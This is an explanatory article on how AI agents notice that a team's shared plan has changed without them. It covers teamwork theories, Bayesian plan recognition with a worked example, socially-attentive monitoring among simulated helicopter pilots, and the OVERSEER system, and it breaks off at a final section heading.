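# How AI agents detect that a human team's plan has changed without them

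## What it means for an agent to lose track of a team's plan

An artificial agent that works with people, such as a robot, a software assistant or a simulated crew member, acts on an estimate of what those people are trying to do. Teams change their plans as they work, often in a few words between members standing close together, and the agent may not hear them. Its estimate is then out of date, and it keeps helping with a plan the team has abandoned. Researchers have studied this problem through the philosophy of joint action, the psychology of conversation, artificial intelligence and statistics.

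Suppose a rescue team is searching the east wing of a damaged hospital while a robot brings stretchers and cutting tools from the lobby. A ceiling starts to sag, the team leader shouts, and the rescuers cross to the west wing. The robot is halfway back to the lobby and doesn't detect any of this, so it loads up and drives to the east wing again. Its map is accurate, its motors work and it arrives on time, but the rescuers are no longer there.

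At the start the rescuers and the robot had a shared plan: the goal, steps and division of work that team members intend together and expect one another to follow. Now there is a plan mismatch, a difference between the plan the agent believes the team is following and the plan the team is following. (A machine's "belief" here means only the estimate that it stores and acts on.)

To find the mismatch without help, the robot needs plan recognition, which means inferring what plan someone is following from their actions or messages. Many systems use a plan library, the set of plans an agent can recognise, and cannot correctly infer a plan outside it. Others store no plans. For each goal the team might have, they use an automated planner to construct a plan that fits the observations. In *Team Plan Recognition*, Rieffer-Champlin (2023) reviewed both kinds and judged the planner-based ones more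 versatile but slower as the number of agents and actions grows. Teams are harder to read than individuals because several people act at once and may split into sub-teams. Six of the seven team methods in the review work offline, on records of finished activities. Only one can run while the team is still at work, which is when the hospital robot would need it.

A shared mental model is team members' compatible understanding of the task, the situation and one another's roles. Lindley, Burlin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams* that members may know different things as long as they understand the differences well enough to coordinate. Research on human teams has linked good shared mental models to better performance, but *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022), a theoretical review, found it still unclear how such models form when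 some members are machines, or how to measure them.

Common ground is what the participants in a conversation or joint task take to be known and accepted by all of them. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) lists knowledge, facts and beliefs as parts of it. The psychologist Herbert Clark, in the chapter *Common ground*, argued that people base joint action only on the information they think the others share. The leader's shout put the move into the rescuers' common ground, and they may well assume that the robot heard it too, without realizing that it has the wrong plan. People in conversation keep correcting such errors, which *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes as updating their common ground "moment by moment", but a robot out of earshot gets no such corrections.

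### What two theories of teamwork require when a plan changes

The theory of joint intentions implies that the rescuers should have told the robot in nearly any circumstances. *On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) introduced the theory with the example of a two-car convoy. Driver A leads, and driver B follows until B recognises the way home. Suppose each driver merely intends to do his part as long as the other does. If A realises that he does not know where B lives, he gives up the intention and may speed away. If B recognises the road, he may pull over to enjoy the scenery. Even if neither happens, the possibility can mislead B, who may see A make an odd turn and wrongly conclude that A has given up.

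The theory therefore requires a stronger bond, called a joint commitment. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal if they mutually believe that it is not yet achieved, mutually know that both want it, and each keep at least a "weak goal" towards it until they mutually believe that it is achieved, that it is impossible, or that the reason for it no longer holds. An agent has a weak goal if it is still pursuing the goal, believes the goal is achieved and wants both to know that, or believes the goal is impossible and wants both to know that. A member who privately discovers that the goal is achieved or impossible therefore stops pursuing it but becomes committed to making that mutually believed, normally by telling the other member. Cohen and Levesque (1991) later used the same convoy example in *Teamwork*.

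A joint commitment also requires a member to keep working until the team has a mutual belief about the goal's status, even if that member suspects the others have quit. A robot built strictly on this theory would keep carrying stretchers to the east wing even if it half suspected that nobody was there. Levesque and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that a member can count on a partner to report a futile goal, and that a team would fall apart if its members quit at the first doubt. But they also assume, for simplicity, that members can always reach the correct mutual belief, and they exclude cases where communication is impossible. If a radio breaks or colleagues forget to report a change, the rule keeps the agent working on the wrong job. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) describes simulated helicopter pilots that took their teammates' silence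 as a sign that all was well.

SharedPlans, the main rival theory, gives members more freedom. *Collaborative plans for complex group action* (Grosz and Kraus, 1996) sets out a version in which a group has a collaborative plan when its members agree on a recipe (a way of doing the task, perhaps with gaps), intend that the group succeed and that each member manage his or her part, and have individual or joint plans for the parts. In the paper's running example, a dinner, Kate makes the appetizer, Dan makes lasagna, and they make dessert together. Kate doesn't need to know Dan's recipe, but she does need to know if they both want the same pan. Plans start partial, become more complete as members make decisions, and become partial again when a step fails.

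Suppose Dan finds that he cannot make the lasagna, and Kate doesn't know. He still intends that the two of them make dinner, and under an axiom of the theory, he considers any action that he believes would help bring that about. Telling Kate is usually such an action, so he tells her. If he drops the whole dinner, however, he has no reason under the plan to tell her, and will do so only for some other reason, such as wanting to cook with her again. Grosz and Kraus write, "Some people communicate in such situations; others do not," and they call the joint-intentions rule "strong and rigid". They offer their own theory as a specification for designing agents, not as a full description of how people behave.

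On this account, the rescuers will tell the robot about the west wing if they think telling it will help the search. They may not if they have forgotten the robot or expect to carry their own gear. Grosz and Hunsberger's later paper, *The Dynamics of Intention in Collaborative Activity*, partly closes this gap. It requires members to revise their intentions about the group's activity only in accordance with a group decision, so that one cook does not settle on dinner at Martha's house while the other settles on Larry's. The rule applies to sub-groups as well as individuals, so rescuers who move to the west wing without consulting the robot break it if the robot is a member of the team. If they regard the robot as equipment, they owe it nothing, and neither theory requires them to regard it as a member.

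So an agent working with people cannot rely on them to report a change of plan, because they may not recognise any obligation to do so. Kaminka and Tambe distinguish passive monitoring, in which an agent waits to be told of a change, from active monitoring, in which it watches its teammates and infers whether the plan has changed. Passive monitoring generally takes less effort but is less reliable.

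### Four ways to be wrong about the plan

A robot standing in an empty corridor with a stretcher may have got there in several ways, and the remedy depends on which.

The simplest way for an agent to lose track of a team's plan is to miss a switch to another plan it knows. A robot might have "search the west wing" in its plan library but miss the switch because it was looking elsewhere or gave the new evidence too little weight against the old. More observation will correct this.

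The robot cannot recognize a new plan that is outside its library. Suppose the rescuers are leaving the building and the robot knows only the two search plans. It will assign whatever it sees to one of them. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) gives a household example. A person pushes a robot arm down because she wants it to carry cups close to the table. The robot's list of things a person might care about does not include distance from the table, so an ordinary learning method will treat the push as evidence about something else. The paper argues that such methods look for the correct hypothesis without checking whether any of the hypotheses is correct.

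Sometimes a team has no single plan for an agent to track, because its members disagree. The leader may regard the east wing as finished while two rescuers expect to go back in ten minutes. Members of a machine-learning research team told Lindley and colleagues about times when everyone believed they shared an objective but understood its priorities, success criteria or next steps differently. They often didn't notice the gap until the next meeting. In a separate scientific team, three people gave three different answers to the same question from an AI agent. An agent that adopts any one of those answers matches only one person's understanding of the plan. It can help by showing people that they disagree.

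In the last kind of failure, the agent knows the plan has changed but keeps following the old one. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*, studied this in language-model agents that cook with unfamiliar partners in simulated kitchens. These agents act through skills, which are long stretches of behaviour, and choose each skill based on what the partner is doing at the time. When the partner switches to something else, the agent may update its estimate of the partner's activity but continue the skill it has already started. The belief-action gap is the share of decisions at which an agent estimates its partner's activity correctly but still acts on an outdated plan. An agent may therefore be good at theory of mind, the ability to attribute goals, intentions and beliefs (including beliefs one knows to be false)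 to others, without being more useful to its team.

A related experiment in *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) suggests why. It tested agents in a grid world, where their beliefs concerned the state of the world rather than a teammate's plan. Changes in whether an agent's stated beliefs were correct explained only a small fraction of its changes of action. Editing the agent's written reasoning strongly shifted its preferred action, while editing an internal representation that predicted how decisive it would be had much less effect. Better plan recognition alone is therefore unlikely to close the gap between belief and action. The agent also needs a rule for when a new belief should interrupt what it is doing, such as Goel and colleagues' test for actions that contradict the current estimate.

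### Detection, diagnosis and repair

Kaminka and Tambe divide the work into three steps. In detection, the agent compares what its teammates should be doing under the shared plan with what they seem to be doing. In diagnosis, it looks for the difference in belief that explains the discrepancy, partly by reasoning backwards from a plan's conditions. For example, somebody who has just begun a plan probably believes that its starting conditions hold. In repair, the agent responds, for example by asking, telling, waiting, replanning or adopting the team's new plan.

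An agent can detect a mismatch without identifying its cause, which may determine what the agent should do. In the hospital example, rescuers who walk into the west wing may believe that the east wing is clear or that it is about to collapse. The robot can safely fetch the gear they left behind if the east wing is clear, but it should stay out if the wing is about to collapse.

An agent can raise a false alarm, reporting a mismatch that does not exist, or it can miss a real one. In the hospital, a false alarm interrupts the rescuers or, worse, deprives them of a stretcher they are still waiting for. If the robot misses a real mismatch, every later delivery is wasted. An alarm that comes twenty minutes late is a miss for those twenty minutes. Because a short question interrupts the rescuers only briefly, the robot can ask on weaker evidence than it would need to abandon a delivery.

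Statisticians have studied the same trade-off for decades under the name of quickest change detection, which aims to notice as soon as possible that a stream of data has begun to come from a different source. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) illustrates it with data that change at sample 500. One procedure raises the alarm 60 samples late, which is a second if there are 60 samples per second and two months if there is one per day. Making the procedure quicker would set off a false alarm at sample 112. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), an account of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, gives the two measures that E. S. Page proposed in 1954: the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed, and the average time until detection when something has.

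### A worked example

Suppose the robot knows two plans, east (search the east wing) and west (search the west wing). Each minute it sees a rescuer do one of four things. Under the east plan, the probabilities are 0.70 for heading to the east wing, 0.10 for heading to the west wing, 0.19 for handling equipment in the lobby, and 0.01 for carrying something out of the main entrance. Under the west plan, they are 0.10, 0.70, 0.16 and 0.04, in the same order. Trips to the entrance are a little more likely under the west plan because the west corridor runs past it.

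The robot revises its belief b in each plan p by Bayes' rule. On seeing action a, it computes

b′(p) = P(a | p) × b(p) ÷ Σ P(a | q) × b(q),

where the sum runs over every plan q in the library. Goel and colleagues use a rule of this form over a fixed library of kitchen skills. The robot begins 90 per cent sure of the east plan. It then sees three trips to the west wing, followed by three out of the main entrance.

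| Observed action | Probability under east | Probability under west | New belief in east | New belief in west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | 90% | 10% |
| To the west wing | 0.10 | 0.70 | 56.25% | 43.75% |
| To the west wing | 0.10 | 0.70 | 15.52% | 84.48% |
| To the west wing | 0.10 | 0.70 | 2.56% | 97.44% |
| Out of the entrance | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.65% | 99.35% |
| Out of the entrance | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.16% | 99.84% |
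| Out of the entrance | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04% | 99.96% |

The method works for the first three actions. The rescuers switch to a plan the robot knows, and the robot identifies it by the second trip. The rescuers then begin to evacuate the building, which is a plan the robot does not know. As the robot watches them leave, its belief in the west plan rises to 99.96 per cent.

The robot's arithmetic is correct, but dividing by the sum makes its beliefs in the known plans add up to one, however badly those plans fit. A trip to the entrance is unlikely under the west plan and only a quarter as likely under the east plan, and Bayes' rule uses only the ratio between the two probabilities. The division therefore removes the evidence that something is wrong, which is how small both probabilities are. Under the west plan, the better fit, three trips to the entrance in a row have a probability of 0.04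 cubed, or about 1 in 15,600, whereas three trips to the west wing have a probability of 0.34.

A low likelihood does not always mean the plan has changed, though, because the joint probability falls with each trip the robot observes. Thirty ordinary trips to the west wing have a joint probability of about 0.00002, which is lower than that of the three strange ones. The robot has to judge likelihood over a window of fixed length, or compare it with the likelihood a known plan would normally produce.

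The same information can also be used by adding a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", under which all four actions are equally likely. If it starts with a probability of 1 per cent, taken from the east plan, it rises to 53 per cent after the same six actions and to 87 per cent after one more trip to the entrance. Bobu and colleagues use a related method. Their robot assumes that people choose an action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power −β × cost, where the cost depends on what the person wants. At β = 0 the person acts at random, and as β grows the person acts closer to perfectly. Designers usually fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues have the robot estimate it together with the person's objective. If β comes out low for every objective on the list, the robot has reason to suspect that the right one is missing. Neither method identifies the new plan, but the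 robot can learn from either that it should ask.

If the agent asks after a single trip to the entrance, it will catch the evacuation within a minute, but it will also raise a false alarm every 25 minutes on average when the team is still searching the west wing. Waiting for two trips in a row takes one more minute and lengthens the average time between false alarms to 650 minutes, or nearly eleven hours, assuming each action is independent of the last. Waiting for a third lengthens it to more than eleven days. An extra minute or two makes such a large difference here because the evacuation looks so unlike a search.

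Many new plans are hard to detect because they resemble old ones. Bobu and colleagues call this the more fundamental limit of their approach. A person may want something that isn't on the robot's list of possible goals and still act in a way the list explains fairly well, so the robot treats the mismatch as slight noise. If the rescuers were carrying patients from the west wing out to the ambulances, the robot would see them head west, then out, then west again. It would never see two trips to the entrance in a row, so an alarm that requires two would not go off.

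## Helicopter pilot agents left behind by their team

In the late 1990s, Kaminka and Tambe studied plan mismatches among simulated helicopter pilots that could observe one another but could not always tell which plan a teammate was following. The pilots flew in teams of one scout and two attackers in ModSAF, a detailed battlefield simulator. All the pilots were software agents, so one that lost track of the shared plan had the wrong model of other software agents.

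In one run, the team was to fly to a waypoint, a fixed position on the map, where the attackers would land and the scout would go ahead to find the enemy. One attacker's sensor failed, so that attacker did not register the waypoint. The other attacker landed, but the one with the failed sensor flew on towards the enemy with the scout, still following a flight plan that its teammates had finished.

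In a different run, all three pilots detected the waypoint. The scout went forward, found the enemy and sent the attackers a message to join it. One attacker never received the message and stayed behind indefinitely, waiting for it, while the other two pilots carried on with the mission.

Kaminka and Tambe collected dozens of similar reports from ModSAF and from a simulated robot-soccer league, and the agents did not detect the problem in any of them. By a preliminary count, more than 30 per cent of the reported failures involved agents that were no longer coordinated with one another. Human observers usually noticed such failures quickly, even when they didn't know the cause. For example, they could tell that something had gone wrong if one attacker was on the ground while the other was still flying.

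Constant radio contact would have prevented some of these failures, but the pilots were operating among enemies, the radio traffic would have been too heavy, and in some cases the radio had broken. Kaminka and Tambe instead had the agents watch the other helicopters, roughly as the human observers did.

### Comparing plans from the top down

The method is called socially-attentive monitoring. An agent using it checks whether teammates are related to each other as they should be, while other checks cover progress towards the goal. Someone watching a convoy can see that two cars are heading in different directions without knowing where the convoy is going. For the pilots, the most important relationship was agreement on the current team plan, which the theories of joint intentions and SharedPlans both require. Kaminka and Tambe (1998), in *What is Wrong With Us?*, took the idea from the psychologist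 Leon Festinger, who proposed in 1954 that people who cannot judge their opinions and abilities objectively compare themselves with others, and do so less the more those others differ from them.

The pilots' plan library is a tree with execute-mission at the top and, below each plan, the plans that can serve it. Each plan has selection conditions for when an agent may start it and termination conditions for when the agent should stop. At any moment an agent follows one path from the top of the tree to the bottom. Before the waypoint, that path runs from execute-mission through fly-flight-plan and fly-route to a particular way of flying. At the waypoint, all three pilots should drop fly-flight-plan and select wait-at-point. Under wait-at-point, the attackers select just-wait and the scout selects scout-forward. The designers mark some plans, including fly-flight-plan and wait-at-point, as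 team plans, which everybody must follow together. Just-wait and scout-forward are individual plans, which may differ between pilots.

A pilot agent knows its own path through the plan tree but has to infer its teammates' paths from how they fly, using a plan-recognition algorithm called RESL (REal-time Situated Least-commitments). For each teammate, RESL lays out the whole plan library and compares the actions each plan would produce with the actions it observes. It tags the plans that match, then the plans above them in the tree. If every plan below a given plan fails to match, RESL rules that plan out too. At this stage, it keeps every path that fits rather than choosing one.

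Several plans usually fit what a pilot is seen doing. Suppose nothing has gone wrong and the team has just reached the waypoint. The two attackers have landed, which fits wait-at-point (W) but also ordered-halt (H), a plan for landing at once on an order from headquarters. The scout is flying low and forward, which fits W but also fly-flight-plan (F). With two candidate plans for each of the three pilots, an observer outside the team has eight possible combinations. An attacker watching its teammates knows its own plan, so it has four. RESL stores each pilot's candidates separately, so its storage grows in proportion to the size of the team, although the number of combinations grows exponentially.

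To choose a combination, the monitoring agent uses a coherence score:

coherence = number of agents ÷ number of distinct plans.

With the scout listed first and the two attackers after it, three of the eight combinations work out as follows.

| Combination | Agents | Distinct plans | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (W,W,W) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (W,W,H) | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| (F,W,H) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The agent takes the combination with the highest score and breaks ties at random. Kaminka and Tambe favor the highest score because the pilots are trying to work together, so they should agree more often than they disagree. Engineers diagnosing a faulty machine often reason similarly, preferring the explanation with the fewest broken parts.

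The agent then compares plans level by level, starting at the top. In the example everyone is on execute-mission, so it moves down a level and finds (W,W,W), where everyone again agrees. The plans below that are individual, so it stops without raising an alarm. The attacker that flew past the waypoint, however, is on F and can see the other attacker on the ground. The one on the ground could be on W or H but not F, so the monitor finds a disagreement at the second level whichever candidate it picks.

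### The broken radio

The missed message comes one step later in the mission. When the scout finds the enemy, the team should move from W to join-scout (J), in which the scout hovers at low altitude and the attackers fly out to it. Kaminka and Tambe tried every permutation of message failures. In the table, only the scout does the monitoring, and the plans are in the order attacker 1, attacker 2, scout.

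| What happens | Plans the pilots follow | Plans the scout infers | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both attackers receive the message | J, J, J | J, J, J | No |
| Attacker 1 does not receive it | W, J, J | W, J, J | Yes |
| Attacker 2 does not receive it | J, W, J | J, W, J | Yes |
| Neither attacker receives it | W, W, J | H, H, J | Yes |
| The scout never identifies the enemy | W, W, W | W, W, W | No |

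The scout raises an alarm whenever there is a plan mismatch, and only then. When only attacker 1 misses the message, as in the original run, the scout also correctly diagnoses the cause, which is that the scout knows where the enemy is and attacker 1 does not.

When neither attacker receives the message, the scout gets their plan wrong. It sees that the two helicopters have not moved, so both could be on W or both on H. The two explanations have the same coherence, so the scout chooses at random, and in this case it chooses H. The alarm is still correct, because neither W nor H is J, but the diagnosis is wrong. The scout would conclude that headquarters had grounded the attackers, when they needed it to repeat its message. Kaminka and Tambe found throughout their tests that a wrong guess about the plan could be good enough for detection, but diagnosis failed every time the guess was wrong.

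In the last row, the mission fails without any breakdown in teamwork. The scout may keep searching forever while the attackers wait, and all three agree about what they are doing. Comparing their beliefs won't reveal a problem, so the agents also need ordinary checks on whether they are making progress.

The results were just as good when an attacker did the monitoring. An attacker left behind on W expects to see the scout flying ahead and the other attacker on the ground. If it sees the scout hovering and the other attacker leaving, it can work out that the team has moved on even though its radio never received the message.

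### Diagnosis and quiet repair

For the missed waypoint, the failing attacker can also work out what it missed by reasoning backwards from the plans' conditions. A pilot that has started a plan probably believes that the plan's selection condition holds, and while it is still following the plan, it must believe that none of the termination conditions hold, or it would have stopped.

Fly-flight-plan ends when a pilot sees the enemy, detects the waypoint or receives an order to halt. The failing attacker is still on that plan, so it has this set of beliefs (¬ means "not"):

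B₁ = {¬waypoint, ¬enemy, ¬halt order}.

It infers that the attacker on the ground is on wait-at-point. The selection condition for that plan is that the pilot has detected the waypoint, and the termination condition is a message from the scout. The other attacker's beliefs should therefore include

B₂ = {waypoint, ¬scout's message}.

The two sets contradict each other only about the waypoint. The failing attacker can now adopt its teammate's belief, which satisfies both the condition for ending its own flight plan and the condition for selecting wait-at-point, so it lands. It has repaired the mismatch without sending a message or having a working waypoint sensor.

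This again depends on guessing the right plan. If the attacker had assumed its teammate was following the ordered-halt plan, it would have inferred an order from headquarters. It would still have landed, but it would have been following the wrong plan.

Quiet repair also needs a way to decide which pilot is right. In their 1998 paper, Kaminka and Tambe assumed that a sensor may fail to report a landmark but will never report one that is not there. Under that assumption, a pilot that has detected a landmark is always right, and one that has not should defer to it. If the monitoring agent has the extra information, it tells the others. Without the assumption, an attacker that landed in the wrong place could cause a teammate that was working correctly to land there too. Kaminka and Tambe add in *I'm OK, You're OK, We're OK* that agents which adopt one another's plans may deadlock or loop; for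 example, if A switches to B's plan just as B switches to A's, they still disagree.

The 1998 paper tested detection, diagnosis and repair together, with only one pilot monitoring the others. The monitor was an attacker in half the runs and the scout in the other half. In 14 cases, at least one pilot failed to detect the landmark. The monitor detected 11 of these failures, while pilots that checked only their own sensors would have detected none. It diagnosed 9, and the repair worked in all 9. In two of the three cases it missed, all three pilots had failed to detect the landmark together, so there was no difference to find. In the third, both attackers, including the monitor, had missed the landmark, and the monitor thought the scout flying ahead was flying along with them.

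Simply copying a teammate would not have worked as well. If one attacker mistakenly flew past the landmark, an attacker copying it would have done the same, and the scout had no teammate in the same role to copy.

A pilot can apply the same reasoning to messages. In another run, the enemy shot down the scout, and only some of the pilots saw it. Those pilots began exchanging messages about who should take over the scout's role. The pilots that had not seen the crash could not interpret these messages and ignored them. A pilot running the monitoring system instead inferred that its teammates had started to replan. It reasoned that they would do so only if waiting for the scout had become pointless, and concluded that the scout could not complete its task.

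### What a single monitor can guarantee

Kaminka and Tambe call a detector sound if it never raises a false alarm and complete if it never misses a mismatch. They used the waypoint scenario, which has eight permutations, to work out what a monitor can guarantee. The table below shows the results when attacker 1 monitors the team by choosing the most coherent explanation, then by choosing the least coherent one. The last column shows the results when the scout chooses the most coherent explanation.

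| Who misses the waypoint | Mismatch? | Attacker 1, most coherent | Attacker 1, least coherent | Scout, most coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | No | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm |
| Attacker 1 | Yes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Attacker 2 | Yes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Both attackers | Yes | Miss | Detected | Detected |
| Scout | Yes | Miss | Detected | Detected |
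| Attacker 1 and scout | Yes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| Attacker 2 and scout | Yes | Detected | Detected | Detected |
| All three | No | No alarm | False alarm | No alarm |

An agent that picks the most coherent explanation never raises a false alarm, as long as the candidates for each pilot include its true plan. Suppose all three pilots are on W. Then (W,W,W) is among the combinations and has the highest possible score. The agent may choose another combination with the same score, but any such combination also puts everyone on a single plan, so the agent raises no alarm.

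The two misses occur because the rule favours agreement. When both attackers fly past the waypoint, attacker 1 sees the scout flying forward and cannot tell whether the scout is on F with them or on W without them, so the rule selects F.

Choosing the least coherent explanation has the opposite effect. If two pilots really are on different plans, the true combination of plans is among the candidates and contains a disagreement. The least coherent candidate must then contain one too, so the agent always raises the alarm. But it also raises the alarm when nothing is wrong, as it did in all eight cases in this scenario, so the alarm is useless without a further check.

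No other way of using coherence will give a single monitor both guarantees. Attacker 1 on F has the same evidence about the scout whether the scout is on F or on W. A fixed rule must give the same answer in both cases, so it will be wrong in one of them. The attacker needs other evidence, such as a reply from the scout.

The agent can at least ask less often. Kaminka and Tambe's more elaborate version keeps both the most and the least coherent explanations. If both contain a disagreement, there is certainly a mismatch, and if neither does, there is certainly none. The agent needs to ask only when one contains a disagreement and the other doesn't. In the waypoint scenario, that happens in four of the eight cases, whereas an agent relying on only the least coherent explanation would have to check all eight.

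### Why a team of monitors can do better

The scout makes no errors in the table, although it uses the simple rule, because it can tell the two plans apart by watching the attackers, who fly on F and land on W. The attackers can't tell the plans apart by watching the scout, which looks the same to them on both. If the scout is on W and sees the attackers in the air, they cannot be on W too, so it raises the alarm.

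Kaminka and Tambe turned this into a general result. They call an agent a key agent for two plans if an observer can always tell from its behaviour which one it is following. To an observer, the pilots' four team plans look like this.

| Team plan | Attackers | Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Fly-flight-plan (F) | Fly | Flies |
| Wait-at-point (W) | Land | Flies |
| Ordered-halt (H) | Land | Lands |
| Join-scout (J) | Fly | Lands or hovers |

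No two rows are the same, so every pair of plans has at least one key agent. If that is true, and every team member watches the key agents and chooses the most coherent explanation, the team as a whole detects every mismatch and raises no false alarms.

There are no false alarms because no individual monitor raises one. To see why there are no misses, suppose some members are on plan P and others on plan Q, and take a key agent for those two plans, whose behaviour cannot fit both. If the key agent is on P, the members on Q will see it doing something that Q cannot explain, and vice versa. If it is on a third plan, its behaviour still cannot fit both P and Q, so the members on at least one of those plans will be unable to explain it.

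The pilots can detect a change of plan without messages, but each keeps only one explanation of its teammates' behavior, which may be wrong. If some pair of plans has no key agent, two pilots can follow different plans while each believes the other is following the same one. Designers can look for such pairs before the mission and require the agents to send a message at those points.

The theorem guarantees only that some agent will detect the mismatch, and it may not be the agent that needs to know. When both attackers miss the waypoint, only the scout can detect the mismatch. The attackers will keep flying until the scout contacts them, and if the radio is also broken, the scout's detection will not be enough to make them land.

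### Testing the conditions

The proofs assume that RESL considers every plan a teammate might be following. This is reasonable for programs, because the designers who wrote the pilots' plans can give the monitor those plans too. It is much less reasonable for people, who make up new plans as they go.

As with the hospital robot, an agent can mistake a plan missing from the library for one that is in it. If the attackers land to pick up the crew of a crashed helicopter, a scout following W will conclude that they are following W too and raise no alarm. Gaps in the library can also cause false alarms. If the library only describes waiting attackers as sitting on the ground, and one of them waits by hovering behind a ridge, RESL will wrongly rule out W for that attacker.

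The theorems also apply only to what Kaminka and Tambe call a simple team, in which every member takes part in every team plan. Many teams divide into sub-teams. In the robot-soccer league, their eleven software players formed four, each with its own plan. A defender and an attacker are supposed to follow different plans, so the monitor needs a record of who belongs to which sub-team before it can treat a difference as a failure. If rescuers agreed on the spot that two of them would stay in the east wing while the rest went west, a monitor without a record of that agreement would report a mismatch.

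In some cases two agents should never be on the same plan. The helicopters attack by hiding behind a hill, rising to shoot and hiding again, and some versions of the plan forbid two of them to shoot at once. To detect this kind of failure, the monitor looks for matching plans instead of differing ones, which reverses the guarantees for a single monitor. It now catches every failure if it uses the most coherent explanation, and avoids false alarms if it uses the least coherent one. Kaminka and Tambe could not extend their result for a whole team of monitors to this case, because it relies on key agents to reveal when plans differ, and here the failure occurs when plans match.

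Every member must also be able to observe the key agents, which gets harder as a team grows. In *Detecting Disagreements in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Teams*, Kaminka (2009) notes that agents in large teams become physically and logically disconnected from their peers, while the number of possible coordination failures grows exponentially. The paper presents a method whose running time grows linearly with the number of agents and tests it on problems with thousands of agents.

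The theorems treat any difference between team plans as a failure, but members of a working team rarely switch plans at the same instant. Kaminka and Tambe measured how long these disagreements last in their soccer teams, using recorded games in which they knew every player's plan for certain. They timed each disagreement from when the first player in a sub-team selected a new plan until all its members agreed again, and averaged the result over a game of 6,000 time steps.

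| Sub-team | Average time to agreement, no messages | Average time to agreement, with messages |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 goalies | 32.80 steps | 5.79 steps |
| 1997 defenders | 57.5 steps | 6.81 steps |
| 1998 goalies | 13.28 steps | 3.65 steps |
| 1998 defenders | 12.99 steps | 3.98 steps |

Even with messages, the players took several steps to agree. A monitor that reported every difference immediately would interrupt them during many ordinary switches, although none of those alarms would be false under the theorems' definition. It would do better to wait a few steps before reporting a difference.

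The 1998 players coped better without messages because they were better at sensing the state of the game and could often select the right plan themselves. The scores fit this explanation. Against the same opponent, the 1997 team lost by an average of 3.38 goals with messages and 4.36 without, a statistically significant difference. The 1998 team lost by an average of 1.53 goals with messages and 2.13 without, which was not a significant difference.

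### Inferring the plan from overheard messages

*Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes OVERSEER, a system that monitors a distant team it cannot watch directly. It listens to the routine messages that team members send one another and infers what each of them is doing. The team members were again all software. The main test team had 11 agents, including eight helicopter pilots, a route planner and an information agent, which worked together to evacuate civilians in a simulation. Because OVERSEER was outside the team, the model that could be wrong was an observer's model of the team rather than a team member's.

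For the agents to report their state to OVERSEER regularly and in enough detail would have taken about 50,000 messages in a 15-minute run. Announcing the start and end of every plan would have taken about 2,000. The agents normally sent about 100, or roughly one for every 20 changes of state, so most of the time OVERSEER had to estimate what they were doing without hearing from them.

It first treated each agent separately. If it heard an agent announce the start of a plan, it took that as certain. Between messages it used the average duration of each plan, with the probability that a plan has ended after time t set to

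1 − e^(−λt), where λ = 1 ÷ average duration.

For a plan that lasts a minute on average, the formula gives a 63 per cent chance that the agent has finished after one minute. Real durations varied too much for the formula to work well by itself. Flying a route could take 15 seconds or nearly two minutes, and some agents sent only one or two messages in an entire run, so errors had a long time to build up. The average accuracy was below 4 per cent.

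The researchers then had OVERSEER assume that the agents were coordinating successfully. When one transport helicopter announces that it has started transport operations, OVERSEER infers that the other transports have started too. Because transport operations are part of a larger plan shared with the escorts, it also infers that the escorts have begun escort operations. A single message can therefore update the estimate for the whole team. Adding this assumption raised accuracy by 15 to 30 percentage points, even when OVERSEER chose at random among the remaining explanations.

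OVERSEER also used the absence of messages as evidence. It learned from an earlier run which changes of plan the team normally announced. It could seldom predict which helicopter would find the civilians first, but it could predict that one of them would report finding them. If no report had come, the team had probably not reached that step.

If only one plan can follow the one-minute plan, and OVERSEER did not expect a message, it would put the chance that the team has moved on after a minute at 63 per cent. If the team always announces the change and no message is lost, silence reduces that chance to zero. If one message in ten is lost, the chance is about 6 per cent, a tenth of 63. OVERSEER assigns the other 57 percentage points to a state in which the agents have finished the plan but not started the next.

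The researchers measured accuracy by checking, at between 22 and 45 points in each run, whether OVERSEER's most likely explanation matched what the agents were doing. With all the techniques combined, it was right 84 per cent of the time on average, and between 72 and 97 per cent in individual runs. The researchers also gave five people new to the task the messages from three of the runs, along with the plan library and the average durations. These novices were right about 60 per cent of the time. An expert, the paper's first author, did better than OVERSEER in one of the three runs and worse in the other two.

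To test the effect of lost messages, the researchers hid a random 10 per cent of messages from OVERSEER in the same three runs, repeating each run three times, and set its probability of seeing each message to 0.9 instead of 1. Accuracy hardly changed in the run where it had originally been lowest, fell by less than 8 per cent in the run where it had been highest, and fell by slightly more than 10 per cent in the third. The evacuation agents still received every message, so the test shows that OVERSEER can track a team that is communicating normally even when it misses some of the messages, but not what happens when a team member misses one and falls behind, as the attacker did in ModSAF.

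OVERSEER is less well suited to that case because, to save computation, it uses one copy of the plan library for the whole team, with each plan labelled by the sub-team that should follow it. Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe report in *Monitoring Deployed Agent Teams* that this took 66 nodes for 11 agents, compared with 726 for a separate copy per agent. But with a single copy, OVERSEER cannot represent two members of a sub-team on different team plans. It can still detect some disagreements, because a message may refer to a step that does not fit its estimate of where the team is in the plan. It could also detect when an expected message was late or missing.

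The learned expectations about messages were least useful in two runs with relatively many failures, in which agents crashed or stopped responding. OVERSEER had learned the team's habits from successful runs. When something went wrong, the agents sent messages about the failure instead of the usual ones, so the expectations no longer narrowed down what the team was doing. The estimates based on plan durations worked better in those runs, and combining the two techniques still worked better than using either alone.

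## Military agents that infer a squad's changed plan

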